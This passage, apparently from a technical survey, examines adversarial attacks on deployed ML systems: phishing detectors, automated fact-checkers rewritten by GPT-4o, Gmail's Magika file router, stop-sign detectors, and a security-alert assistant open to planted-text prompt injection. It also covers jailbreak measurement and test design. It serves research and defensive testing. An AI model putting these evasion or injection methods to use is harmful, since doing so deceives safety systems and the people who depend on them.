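Suppose their public collection of 100 evasive phishing pages were a random sample, and that 3% of all such pages were the product of optimisation. If the researchers could recognise every optimised page, they would have a $1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$ chance of finding at least one in the collection, so finding none would be good evidence that the true share is below 3%. But optimised pages are hard to recognise, because a stretched logo that a program selected after a hundred trials looks the same as one that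 a phisher stretched on a hunch. If the researchers could recognise only one optimised page in ten, finding none would be good evidence only that the share is below 30%.

The choice of pages also makes optimised attacks harder to find, because the company gave the experts pages that scored close to the threshold. Attackers who optimise usually aim for a safety margin, as in the attacks on ad blockers described earlier, so their best pages would score as clearly harmless and the experts would see only failed or half-finished attempts.

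An attacker can also optimise without gradients by searching with random changes, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* assumes. The search might be easier to detect than the adversarial example it produces, because it can leave a long series of nearly identical inputs in a company's logs. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples. Two members of the team later examined how far phishers automate their attacks, in Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), a talk that also covered 11 evasion tactics in current use.

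The evidence that attackers commonly use simple methods is much stronger than the evidence that they don't use optimised ones. Stretched logos, aged domains and QR codes recur in data from different companies and years, so defenders have good reason to deal with them first. But attackers may be using them because they still work. If defenders kept their logo lists current and stopped trusting domains just for being a few weeks old, the easiest remaining attack might be one that searches for a model's errors.

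### Expertise for a dollar or two

If attackers rely mostly on expertise, the number of experts limits how many good attacks they can produce. Language models could remove that limit. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* on automated fact-checkers, which look up evidence for a claim and then judge whether the claim is true.

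In one attack on an automated fact-checker, the language model GPT-4o paraphrases a claim, and a program checks that the meaning is unchanged. The fact-checker then judges the new version. If its verdict doesn't change, a second copy of GPT-4o analyzes the failed attempts and revises the instructions for the next one. The attacker sees only "true" or "false" and may send at most ten queries per claim. The researchers tested the attack on 500 political claims and compared it with four older methods, which replace individual words or characters.

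| Fact-checker | Best older method | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions | The same, after a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

ClaimBuster is an older system that matches words, so almost any rewording defeats it. On the three modern systems, most of the success came from rewriting with fixed instructions, and revising the instructions added between 4 and 10 percentage points. GPT-4o could already blur a claim without these revisions. The successful rewrites were longer and harder to read, and they contained more words such as "reportedly" and "potentially".

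The gap between the old and new methods is partly due to how they were compared. The older methods need a model's probabilities, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so the researchers used these methods to attack a substitute model and hoped the results would carry over. The rewriting attack could query the real target. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that the version with fixed instructions shows the advantage of rewriting itself. But that version also had access to the real target, so it can't quite isolate that advantage and shows only how little the revised instructions added.

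Some of the successes may not be errors, because a rewrite can change whether a claim is true. "The senator took the money" can be false while "The senator reportedly took the money" is true, because someone did report it. The check that rewrites kept the original meaning used two similarity scores and GPT-4o, which also wrote the rewrites. People helped set the score thresholds using 200 other pairs of claims, but nobody checked the successful rewrites by hand. The results also come from a single run.

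Bethany and colleagues also report that each claim cost 30 to 50 cents and took 45 to 90 seconds. At success rates of 20% to 40%, each successful rewrite on the modern systems cost roughly $0.75 to $2.50. The phishing contest's query counts left out the teams' skill and time, but this cost includes both because the model supplies them. Someone still has to set up the program. The study shows that a propagandist could buy such rewrites but gives no evidence that any have.

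The defence in the last column uses another language model to rewrite each claim in plain words before it reaches the fact-checker. It roughly halved the attack's success on Verifact and Perplexity and cut it by about two-thirds on ICL. But the fact-checker's operator has to run this step on every claim, because it can't tell in advance which ones are disguised, while the attacker only has to process the claims worth disguising.

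## Whether a more robust model makes a safer system

Making a model harder to fool may reduce the harm attackers do, or they may do the same harm in another way. The benefit depends on what the product does with the model's errors. Researchers have studied the effects of such errors in Gmail's malware filter and in software that recognises road signs, with different results.

### An attachment sent to the wrong scanner

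Thorough malware scans take a lot of time and computing power, so Gmail checks attachments in stages. A fast check first looks for signs of known malware. A router then identifies each attachment's type and passes it to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. One of Gmail's routers is Magika, a neural network that recognises file types. Google also uses Magika for Google Drive and Safe Browsing, and it processes hundreds of billions of files a week.

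*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes how a team from Google and Google DeepMind, led by Milad Nasr, attacked Magika with Gmail's permission and then helped to repair it. Someone who wants to email a malicious PDF could try to fool the PDF scanner, which is hard, or make Magika mistake the PDF for another file type. If Magika makes that mistake, the PDF scanner never receives the file, so it can't detect it even with 100% robust accuracy.

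Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail used the same parameters, so the attackers had white-box access. Magika reads only the first 512 bytes of a file, 512 from the middle and the last 512. Their program used gradients to find the most influential of these 1,536 bytes, tried new values for them, kept the best change and repeated. Changing five bytes made Magika mislabel 90% of files.

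Many of those changes would have damaged the file. A PDF, for example, normally has to begin with certain characters, or the computer won't open it as a PDF. The team therefore repeated the attack on seven common formats and changed only bytes the file doesn't need, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. This time 13 bytes were enough in 90% of cases, and with more bytes the attack always succeeded. The small number shows only how fragile the router was. A real attacker could change more than 13 bytes, since nobody looks at a PDF's hidden comments.

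These percentages describe Magika alone. The files came from Magika's own test collection, ten for each of 113 types, and an attack counted as a success if Magika named the wrong type. The team sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to find out whether a misrouted file could reach an inbox.

Gmail also blocks any attachment whose name ends in ".exe", and it appears to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika assigns, so the team removed the ending. It also chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs had not detected, and altered it to fool older tools for recognising file types. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account that the team controlled. The PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the attacker would have to persuade the victim to restore the ending.

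The paper's summary reports the 90% success rate against Magika and the delivery of malware through Gmail in one sentence, as if the second followed from the first. The single delivery proves that misrouting a file can be enough to get malware delivered, but not that 90% of malicious files would arrive. That share also depends on the signature check, the rules about file names and how often the wrong scanner still detects the malware, and the paper gives no rates for these.

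### A repair that relies on a secret

The team first tried to make Gmail's private model different from the public one by retraining Magika from a new random starting point, so that an attacker would have to develop attacks on a substitute model. With one substitute and ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 35% of the time. But attackers who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded almost as often as with the real model. Changing which bytes the private model read also helped at first, but with enough substitutes the attack again succeeded more than 90% of the time.

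Adversarial training, the usual way to raise robust accuracy, worked poorly for Magika. Training against ten-byte changes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded nearly every time.

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model processes them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten. Full encryption would make every file look like noise, but a single round leaves enough of a pattern for the model to learn from. An attacker without the key can't predict what the model will receive. Even with 512 substitute models trained on other keys, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per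 file.

The drop from 90% to 20% overstates the improvement a little, because the first attacker knew the model's parameters and the second didn't. The improvement is still large, since attackers with many substitute models had nearly matched the white-box result against the simpler defences. An attacker who stole the key could succeed again, and the team accepts that someone able to send Gmail a very large number of trial files might also succeed. A white-box test that included the key would therefore show little of the benefit.

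Supporters of testing models by themselves can cite this case as evidence. A gradient attack exposed a weakness in a product that people use every day, and the repair made the weak component harder to fool. The paper presents the case as one where a real attacker would benefit from using adversarial examples.

The Gmail case also supports the critics. Nobody would have thought of attacking a file-type model without first asking how malware gets into an inbox. Choosing a repair by robust accuracy would also have led to the wrong one, because adversarial training would have raised robust accuracy but misrouted more ordinary files. The rule about names ending in ".pdf" stopped the simplest version of the attack without machine learning. Gmail might have closed the remaining gap with another rule, such as sending every file without an extension to several scanners. The team didn't test this,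 and it would bring back some of the extra scanning that the router is meant to avoid.

### Attacked stop signs in a simulator

One misrouted file can be enough to deliver malware, but a car gets many chances to recognise a stop sign as it approaches. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined whether published attacks on sign detectors would actually make a car drive past the stop line.

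The researchers printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and measured how often a detector found the sign on each stretch of road. In a driving simulator, they then removed detections to match the share missed on the road and ran the rest of the driving software. This included a tracker, which follows objects from one frame to the next, and a planner and controls from real driving systems. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed.

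The car stopped every time. It always detected the sign before it needed to brake, and the tracker kept the sign in memory when the detector briefly lost it.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the camera image with width

$$s = \frac{fL}{D}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length. At a steady speed, the car spends equal time on every metre of road, so the frequency of each image size is proportional to $1/s^2$. The camera therefore sees the sign small far more often than large. Earlier attacks had practised on all sizes equally. The new ones used the realistic mixture and concentrated on the stretch between the point where the detector first sees the sign and the last point where the car can still stop.

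| Detector | Attack | Sign missed, average over all distances | Speed | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Published | 71.2% | 25 mph | 0% |
| YOLO v2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 25 mph | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | Published | 53.3% | 30 mph | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 30 mph | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | Published | 41.0% | 35 mph | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 35 mph | 100% |

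The redesigned attacks succeeded less often at lower speeds, where the car can brake later. At 25 miles per hour, the attack on YOLO v3 succeeded in 40% of runs and the one on YOLO v5 in 10%. The average success rate over all cases was about 70%.

The detector's average error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. YOLO v2 missed 71.2% of detections and its car always stopped, while YOLO v5 missed only 62.3% and its car never stopped at 35 miles per hour. The 71.2% figure is also inflated, because it counts every miss beyond 20 metres as a success for the attack, and at that distance YOLO v2 didn't detect even an ordinary stop sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The published attack had an effect only within the last 10 metres, which was more or less too late to change whether the car stopped.

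Other parts of the car also affected whether attacks succeeded. In one setting, the tracker dropped a sign after five missed frames, and a published attack made a gently braking car run the sign in half the trials. Harder braking reduced this to zero with the same detector, but the redesigned attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

Not all the early attacks were harmless. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. All these attackers had full access to the detector. The simulator also removed detections at random. On a real road, misses probably come in consecutive frames, which are harder for a tracker to bridge, so the simulations may understate the danger.

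### Signs that stay in a car's memory

Wang and some of the same researchers later tried published attacks on real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them around the roof of a car park, past altered stop signs and speed limit signs. They made the patterns on the signs using public detectors, because the manufacturers keep their own detectors secret, and drove past each sign three times.

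The attacks failed every time in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They worked all three times in the other two, which both involved the same car's stop sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the attacks' original tests on detectors that hadn't been used to make the patterns.

The researchers found that three of the cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. In one test, they showed a sign to a parked car for a second, hid it for a minute and then drove on. The car still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the detector at every moment when it could notice the sign. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, fooling it once is enough. If there are $m$ such moments, and the attack works with probability $x$ at each, independently of the others, the chances of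 success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and faking one about 97%.

These formulas also show that the value of a more robust detector depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose the detector lowers $x$ from 0.9 to 0.7. Over five moments, the attacker's chance of hiding a sign falls from 59% to 17%. The chance of faking one falls only from 99.999% to 99.8%, so the same improvement in robustness gives almost no added protection against fake signs.

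Memory doesn't fully explain the test results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the attacks fooled has it. The researchers call memory a possible major factor, but the secret detectors may also differ a lot from the public ones. For safety, the cars drove at only five miles per hour. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four at 30 miles per hour, so the tested cars had far more chances to detect the sign than they would in traffic. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign, so the test didn't measure whether any car would have stopped.

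### Robust detectors in moving cars

Neither study tested whether a better-defended detector makes the whole car safer, but *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did. Its defence uses random numbers to generate a new set of slightly different detectors for every frame, then combines their answers. Like Gmail's key, the random numbers are secret, so an attacker can't plan for them. In a driving simulator, a car with this defence was able to stop safely at a stop sign covered with adversarial patches.

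A defence that makes each answer more reliable can also delay braking, because the extra detectors take time to run. On the kind of computer used in cars, one detector processed 66.9 frames per second, while ten running continuously processed 5.4. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 23 centimetres between frames with one detector and 2.9 metres with ten.

Wu and colleagues avoid most of the delay with a version that normally runs one detector and switches on the others when a tracked object suddenly vanishes. The defence then depends on the tracker as well. An attack that hid the sign from the start could in principle avoid triggering the other detectors, because the sign would never have been tracked.

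Some newer driving systems have fewer parts that could absorb an error. In an end-to-end planner, a neural network turns sensor data more or less directly into a path for the car. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested such planners on recorded drives, using patterns that an attacker could print. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases in which the car came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. Another planner was barely affected by the printed patterns but did much worse under attacks that altered the image digitally. Making the model more robust probably matters more in these systems than in one with a separate tracker and planner. It would not prevent the attack with roadside boxes described earlier, which stops a car even when its detector is working perfectly.

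### The case for ordinary security first

Raff and colleagues argue that even if a more robust model would help, most organisations would do more good by spending the money elsewhere. Their paper circulated in 2023 and appeared in 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The published version keeps the same cost model but adds a caution that its ratings apply to an average company, not to every possible victim.

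They rate attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. Besides evasion, they consider poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and inversion, in which an attacker extracts the data or copies the model.

| Attack | Can only send inputs | Knows some details | Knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion or theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
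| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means a company has effective defences other than a robust model. For inversion, Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy, although its guarantee can fail when a filter removes duplicates before training. "Impractical" means getting the necessary knowledge would cost the attacker too much. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

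The argument against relying on model robustness is strongest when the attacker knows everything about a company's model. Such an attacker has usually broken into the company's computers already and can do simpler things than fool the model. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter a scan so that a model misreads it, but it would be easier to edit the medical record. The company would do better to keep the intruder out than to make the model more robust.

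Real-world incidents support this. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys. In another case, a face recognition company exposed its code and training data through a misconfigured web service, which could have given attackers the knowledge for a white-box attack. Configuring the service correctly would have prevented the exposure.

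Their other suggestions are also ordinary precautions, such as requiring a credit card to use the model, retraining it every few months so that old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of inputs. If reviewers check 1,000 inputs and find no attack, they can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.3% of all inputs, provided they would recognise one.

The condition given earlier for when a robust model is worth having left out the cost of training it. With that included, a company that expects $N$ inputs and pays an extra $D$ for training should choose the robust model if

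$$N\,\big[\,c_a\,p\,(A-z) - c_n\,(1-p)\,z\,\big] > D$$

As before, a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, the robust model lowers the accuracy $A$ by $z$, and $c_a$ and $c_n$ are the costs of a successful attack and an ordinary error. (The general formula printed in the paper is missing a factor of $z$, but its result for equal costs is correct.)

Suppose that an online shop screens a million orders for fraud, with $A$ at 95%, $p$ at 1% and $z$ at half a percentage point. If every error costs $20, the robust model saves

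$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \$20 \times (0.01 \times 0.945 - 0.99 \times 0.005) = \$90{,}000$$

If an ordinary model costs $5,000 to train, a robust version might cost 100 times as much, and the shop would lose about $400,000 overall. A shop with ten million orders would save $900,000, which is more than the extra cost of the robust model. The smaller shop would also gain if each successful fraud cost it $200, since it would then save about $1.8 million.

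Raff and colleagues make similar exceptions based on their cases. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also consider a robust model one of the few workable defences when customers receive the software itself, because attackers can then reverse-engineer it. Researchers did this to the antivirus company Cylance's product. They extracted the list it used to recognise harmless programs and added text from the list to malware, which the product then let through.

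They also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest remaining attack.

### The cost model applied to Gmail

The table of ratings fits Gmail badly because it lists white-box evasion as impractical, and Google had published Magika's parameters online. The exceptions to the table fit Gmail much better, because publishing a model gives attackers even more access than selling them the software does.

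The formula does well on adversarial training. Google handles so many files that it can ignore the training cost, but not the loss of accuracy. Most people who email malware presumably haven't altered it to fool Magika, and a less accurate router misdirects some of their files too. It is therefore natural to count only malicious attachments and give both kinds of error the same cost. With an accuracy of 99% and a loss of two percentage points, the robust model is worth having only if

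$$p > \frac{z}{A} = \frac{0.02}{0.99} \approx 2\%$$

For adversarial training to make the system safer, more than one malicious attachment in 50 would have to be an attack on Magika. This estimate assumes that accuracy falls as much on malicious files as on others, and that the robust model stops attacks as reliably as it handles other files. The second assumption favors the robust model, because an attacker could defeat it by changing a few more bytes. Rejecting adversarial training was the right decision.

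The secret key is much easier to justify because the team found that it had little effect on accuracy. If it lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and cut the attacker's success from 100% to 20%, it would be worth using once about one malicious attachment in 800 was an attack on Magika. The accuracy loss is a made-up figure, but if the real loss is smaller, the key would be worth using at an even lower rate of attacks. The defence is also as much ordinary security as robust machine learning, since it works by denying attackers information that Google had been giving away.

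The formula has a gap that the driving studies make plain. It charges the full cost $c_a$ whenever an attack fools the model. If only a share $q$ of the model's errors leads to the harm that the attacker wants, the condition without training costs becomes

$$c_a\,p\,q\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

In the simulator, $q$ was zero for the published stop sign attacks and rose to 100% for some of the redesigned ones, although the detectors' error rates changed much less. For Gmail, one delivered PDF shows only that $q$ is above zero. Google could estimate $q$ without computing any adversarial examples, by sending a few hundred malicious files to the wrong scanners and counting how many get through.

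## How to write and score a test that starts from the attacker's goal

Google could count the misrouted malicious files that reach an inbox, because everyone agrees that none should. For many other products, testers first have to decide which results count as a successful attack, and then what to measure.

### Deciding what counts as success

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their computers, and a successful tester can usually show something definite, such as a file that should have been out of reach. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, by Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, extends the idea to attacks that don't require breaking in. Under its definition, an attacker has penetrated an AI system if they can feasibly make it violate one of its operational objectives, meaning the results it is supposed to deliver even under attack. A learned model must have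 substantially shaped the behaviour, and the testers must have stated a threat model, so a chatbot's random mistake doesn't count.

Their main example is the assistant mentioned earlier that sorts alerts for a company's security team. It summarises logs, suggests how serious each alert is and recommends a response. The objective is to prevent any serious incident from being downgraded, closed or left out of escalation without enough evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker is an outsider who can't log in or alter the model but can write text the assistant will read, such as a web page or a file name connected with the break-in.

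The testers write down in advance what counts as a failure. The assistant fails if it rates a serious alert too low to be escalated, leaves signs of the break-in out of its summary or recommends closing the case. Clumsy wording doesn't count as a failure. The testers first run the assistant without the planted text, to confirm that it normally rates the alert as serious. Then they add the text and repeat the run many times, because the answers vary. They record the model version, the documents retrieved, the tool calls and what finally happened to the alert.

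The number of runs limits what the testers can conclude. If the assistant resists the planted text in all of 30 independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the attack succeeds less than about 10% of the time. If the true rate were close to 10%, an attacker who can set off dozens of alerts would probably succeed at least once.

The test also has to include the analyst. The assistant selects the evidence the analyst sees, so the analyst may approve a bad downgrade in good faith. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to treat human review as a safeguard that can fail.

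They distinguish five verdicts, shown here with an invented result for each.

| Verdict | Possible result for the alert assistant |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Planted text repeatedly gets serious alerts closed |
| Conditional penetration | This happens only if the assistant may read outside web pages |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The summary repeats the planted text, but the alert is still escalated |
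| Non-security failure | The assistant misjudges an alert that nobody has tampered with |
| No observed penetration | Every run ends in escalation |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues present the example only as a plan and report no results from it. Their definition also depends heavily on who writes the objectives. Suppose the imaginary image-sharing site's objective is to delete all graphic violence. Deleting pictures of the official with the gory poster then meets the objective, and the testers will record no penetration. If the objective is that the public can see newsworthy pictures of officials, the same deletion is a failure. A company that writes its own objectives may well overlook people who aren't its customers, so a test plan should name the people who could be harmed.

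### Where the official categories fit badly

Testers who want a ready-made list of goals could use *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and covers both predictive systems, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots.

| NIST category | What the attacker does | Attack described earlier that fits |
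|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Stops others from getting timely and reliable service | Planting text that makes a chatbot refuse |
| Integrity violation | Makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants | Disguising a malicious PDF as another file type |
| Privacy compromise | Obtains restricted information | Recovering secret keys through an output filter |
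| Misuse enablement (generative systems only) | Gets around the owner's restrictions on use | Jailbreaking a chatbot |

These categories are much broader than misclassification, but attacks that exploit a system's policy still fit them badly. The official with the poster doesn't violate the detector's integrity, because the detector is right. Availability is a closer fit, since the attack stops somebody from publishing a picture. But the official doesn't tamper with the training data or the model, or send inputs that waste energy or time, and those are the only ways to attack availability that the taxonomy mentions for predictive systems.

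The taxonomy's scope causes part of the problem. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave conventional attacks on computers to other taxonomies. They don't claim to cover everything, but a tester who worked through their list would probably miss the attack of holding up a poster, which fits neither category.

The photographer's attack on a competitor falls into two categories. Altering landscape photos so that the detector misreads them violates integrity, and getting the competitor suspended violates availability because it denies one person the service. A tester who files the attack only under integrity may stop after counting the detector's errors. Vassilev made this more likely by shortening "integrity violations" to "cause incorrect model output" in a presentation.

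The taxonomy's section on generative systems covers such cases better. It describes outsiders who plant text to stop an assistant from using some of its functions, often with the assistant's own user as the victim. The test string that made Claude refuse fits this description. Decoy problems that make a model reason for longer are harder to place. The taxonomy lists wasted computation under availability, but the user still gets an answer, and the main harm is a larger bill.

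### A test plan for the image-sharing site

A list of attack types is therefore a useful check but a poor place to start. Testers can find more goals by looking at how the system affects people and asking who would want those effects. A plan for the image-sharing site could run as follows.

1. **Name the outcome and the people harmed.** "The site should be robust" is too vague to test. "Nobody loses an account over pictures that break no rule" is something a tester can check, and it identifies the victims.

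2. **List the system policies.** The site has rules for deleting pictures, suspending accounts, choosing detectors and filtering captions. For each rule, the testers ask who would gain if it applied when it shouldn't, or failed to apply when it should. They also ask who would gain from its working exactly as intended, which is how they would find the official.

3. **Decide whether each goal needs a model error.** The photographer's goal needs one, so engineers could make the detector more robust. The official's doesn't, so the site would have to change its rules, for example by exempting news pictures. This tells the site which team has to make the repair.

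4. **State the attacker's access and budget.** The budget covers money, accounts, queries and hours of work. Grosse and colleagues found that 32.8% of the practitioners they surveyed let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave them no access to data, model or outputs. Another 7.4% let outsiders send inputs without seeing the outputs, so an attacker would have to work blind.

5. **Choose the measure and the failure criteria before the test.** Otherwise testers may be tempted to count whatever the attack happened to achieve.

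6. **Try the cheapest route first.** To get a competitor suspended, the photographer could look for unaltered landscapes that the detector already flags by mistake. If there are plenty, nobody needs to compute a perturbation. The testers should move on to trial and error, and then to gradients, only when the easier routes fail or the site has closed them.

Testers also have to state in the plan what the attacker doesn't know. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may depend on a secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by sending queries. A random key like Gmail's can meet both conditions. The site's suspension rule meets neither, because users can see what happens to accounts after three deletions and the site can't keep changing the rule. Testers should therefore assume that attackers know the system policies, even if the company has never published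 them.

### Success, harm, cost and time

Attacker success is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Suspended accounts and unauthorised emails are easy to count, but harmful answers are much harder. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) scored Claude Sonnet 4 in two ways. Attackers "broke" the model 40% of the time by the usual jailbreak measure, but 0% of the time when the researchers counted only answers that could contribute to real harm. They admit that "actionable harm" has no agreed definition, so the 0% depends on their own judgement of what is harmful.

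Testers have to measure harm to legitimate users separately, because a defence can cause it too. A site that deleted every picture would stop people from posting violent ones, but it would also remove everyone else's. Testers can compare the service that users get with and without the defence, and with and without an attack. An average can hide a targeted attack, so testers should also check what happens to the intended victim. If one of a million users loses an account, the share with working accounts falls by only 0.0001 percentage points, although the attacker has succeeded completely.

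The phishing contest showed why attack cost should include human time. The cost means little until a tester compares it with what the attacker stands to gain, as Evtimov and colleagues recommend. If one attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $s$, each success costs $C/s$ on average. An attacker who wants profit will normally give up if $C/s$ exceeds the gain, though one acting out of spite may continue.

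How much harm an attack does often depends on how long the operator takes to notice it and repair the damage. The rogue version of Cline's program was downloaded an estimated 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available. If downloads came at a steady rate, noticing and replacing it within one hour would have prevented about 3,500 of them. Testers can measure the operator's response time by running a drill without telling staff when the attack will begin. They record when someone notices it and when the victims have their normal service back. A suspended photographer may spend most of the delay waiting for an employee to hear the appeal. A leaked secret can't be recovered, so only early detection helps there.

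### Two defences for the same detector

Suppose the site has to choose between two defences for its violence detector, and both make equally few mistakes on unaltered pictures. Testers try small perturbations on 500 violent and 500 harmless pictures. The numbers are invented.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent pictures that a user can disguise | 20 (4%) | 150 (30%) |
| Harmless pictures that an attacker can get deleted | 100 (20%) | 10 (2%) |
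| Robust accuracy | 88% | 84% |

A has the higher robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues describe a malware defender who may not be interested in false positives, and that defender would prefer A by an even wider margin.

To compare the harm, the testers also need to know what the attackers are trying to do. Suppose that each month 1,000 users try to post one particular violent picture, and that each success does $10 of harm before someone reports the picture. Five photographers also try each month to get a competitor suspended. Each runs an editing service that the competitor uses for ten landscapes, so they can alter the pictures slightly but can't choose them. A suspension costs the competitor $5,000 in lost work.

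The site suspends an account after three deletions. If each altered landscape is deleted with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance of a suspension is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, s^k (1-s)^{10-k}$$

The sum is the chance of losing no more than two pictures. With defence A, $s$ is 0.2 and the photographer succeeds 32% of the time. With defence B, $s$ is 0.02 and the success rate is 0.09%. Each picture is ten times as likely to trigger the detector under A, but the three-deletion rule makes a suspension about 370 times as likely.

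The expected harm is a sum over the attackers' goals,

$$H = \sum_g n_g\, s_g\, h_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of attempts at goal $g$, $s_g$ the chance that each succeeds and $h_g$ the harm from each success.

| Expected harm per month | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent pictures that stay up | $400 | $3,000 |
| Wrongful suspensions | $8,055 | $22 |
| Total | $8,455 | $3,022 |

B does much less harm despite its lower robust accuracy, but this result depends on how common sabotage is. With only one such photographer a month, A's total would be about $2,011 and B's about $3,004, so A would be the better choice. The totals are equal at about 1.6 attempts a month.

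The number of attempts may depend on the defence. If one attempt costs the photographer $100, a successful suspension costs about $310 on average under A and about $116,000 under B. A photographer who expected to earn an extra $1,000 from the competitor's absence would attack only under A.

The site could change the rule instead of the detector. Suppose an employee looks at every account before suspending it and prevents nine out of ten wrongful suspensions. A's total then falls to about $1,206 plus the employee's wages, while B's hardly changes. A is again the better detector unless the wages exceed about $1,800 a month. Testing the detectors alone can't show which is better, because that depends on what the site does with their output.

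Readers may disagree with the dollar value that the testers put on a violent picture. The testers should therefore publish the success rate for each goal as well as the total, so that readers can apply their own values. Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers plot defences on several properties at once, such as accuracy and robustness. They note that one can't simply call a new defence an improvement if it is better on one property and worse on another. On a plot of disguised pictures against provoked deletions, neither A nor B would beat the other, which a single figure for robust accuracy wouldn't show.

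### How rigorous such tests can be

People who prefer to test the model by itself can object that the results of system tests aren't comparable. One company's objective is to keep accounts open and another's is to escalate alerts, so there is no common scale. Even tests with the same apparent goal can measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 chances to get a harmful answer to each request, while the other had one. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries works is

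$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

They also sent 160 unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on this model, so much of that method's apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Some of the "harmful" requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

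The judge can distort a comparison too. If attacks really succeed at a rate $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share $t$ of the successes but also counts a share $f$ of the failures, the expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, $t$ is 0.76 and $f$ is 0.16 on the first system, while $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.3 on the second.

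These reasons to design tests carefully also apply to tests of models. Vassilev and colleagues write that published results on defences are already "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what is being measured, comparing only like quantities, checking that the test cases represent the real goal, and reporting the judge's errors for each system. A test that counts suspended accounts avoids judge errors because it needs no judge to interpret an answer.

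The objection is stronger for comparisons between different products. Allahbakhsh and colleagues concede that there is no accepted scale for severity, so one team may report a single harmful answer as critical while another dismisses repeated manipulation as a quality problem. Whole products also have no equivalent of the shared perturbation limits that make models comparable. But a company mostly needs to know whether a repair made its own product safer, and it can find out by running the same attacks with the same budget before and after the repair.

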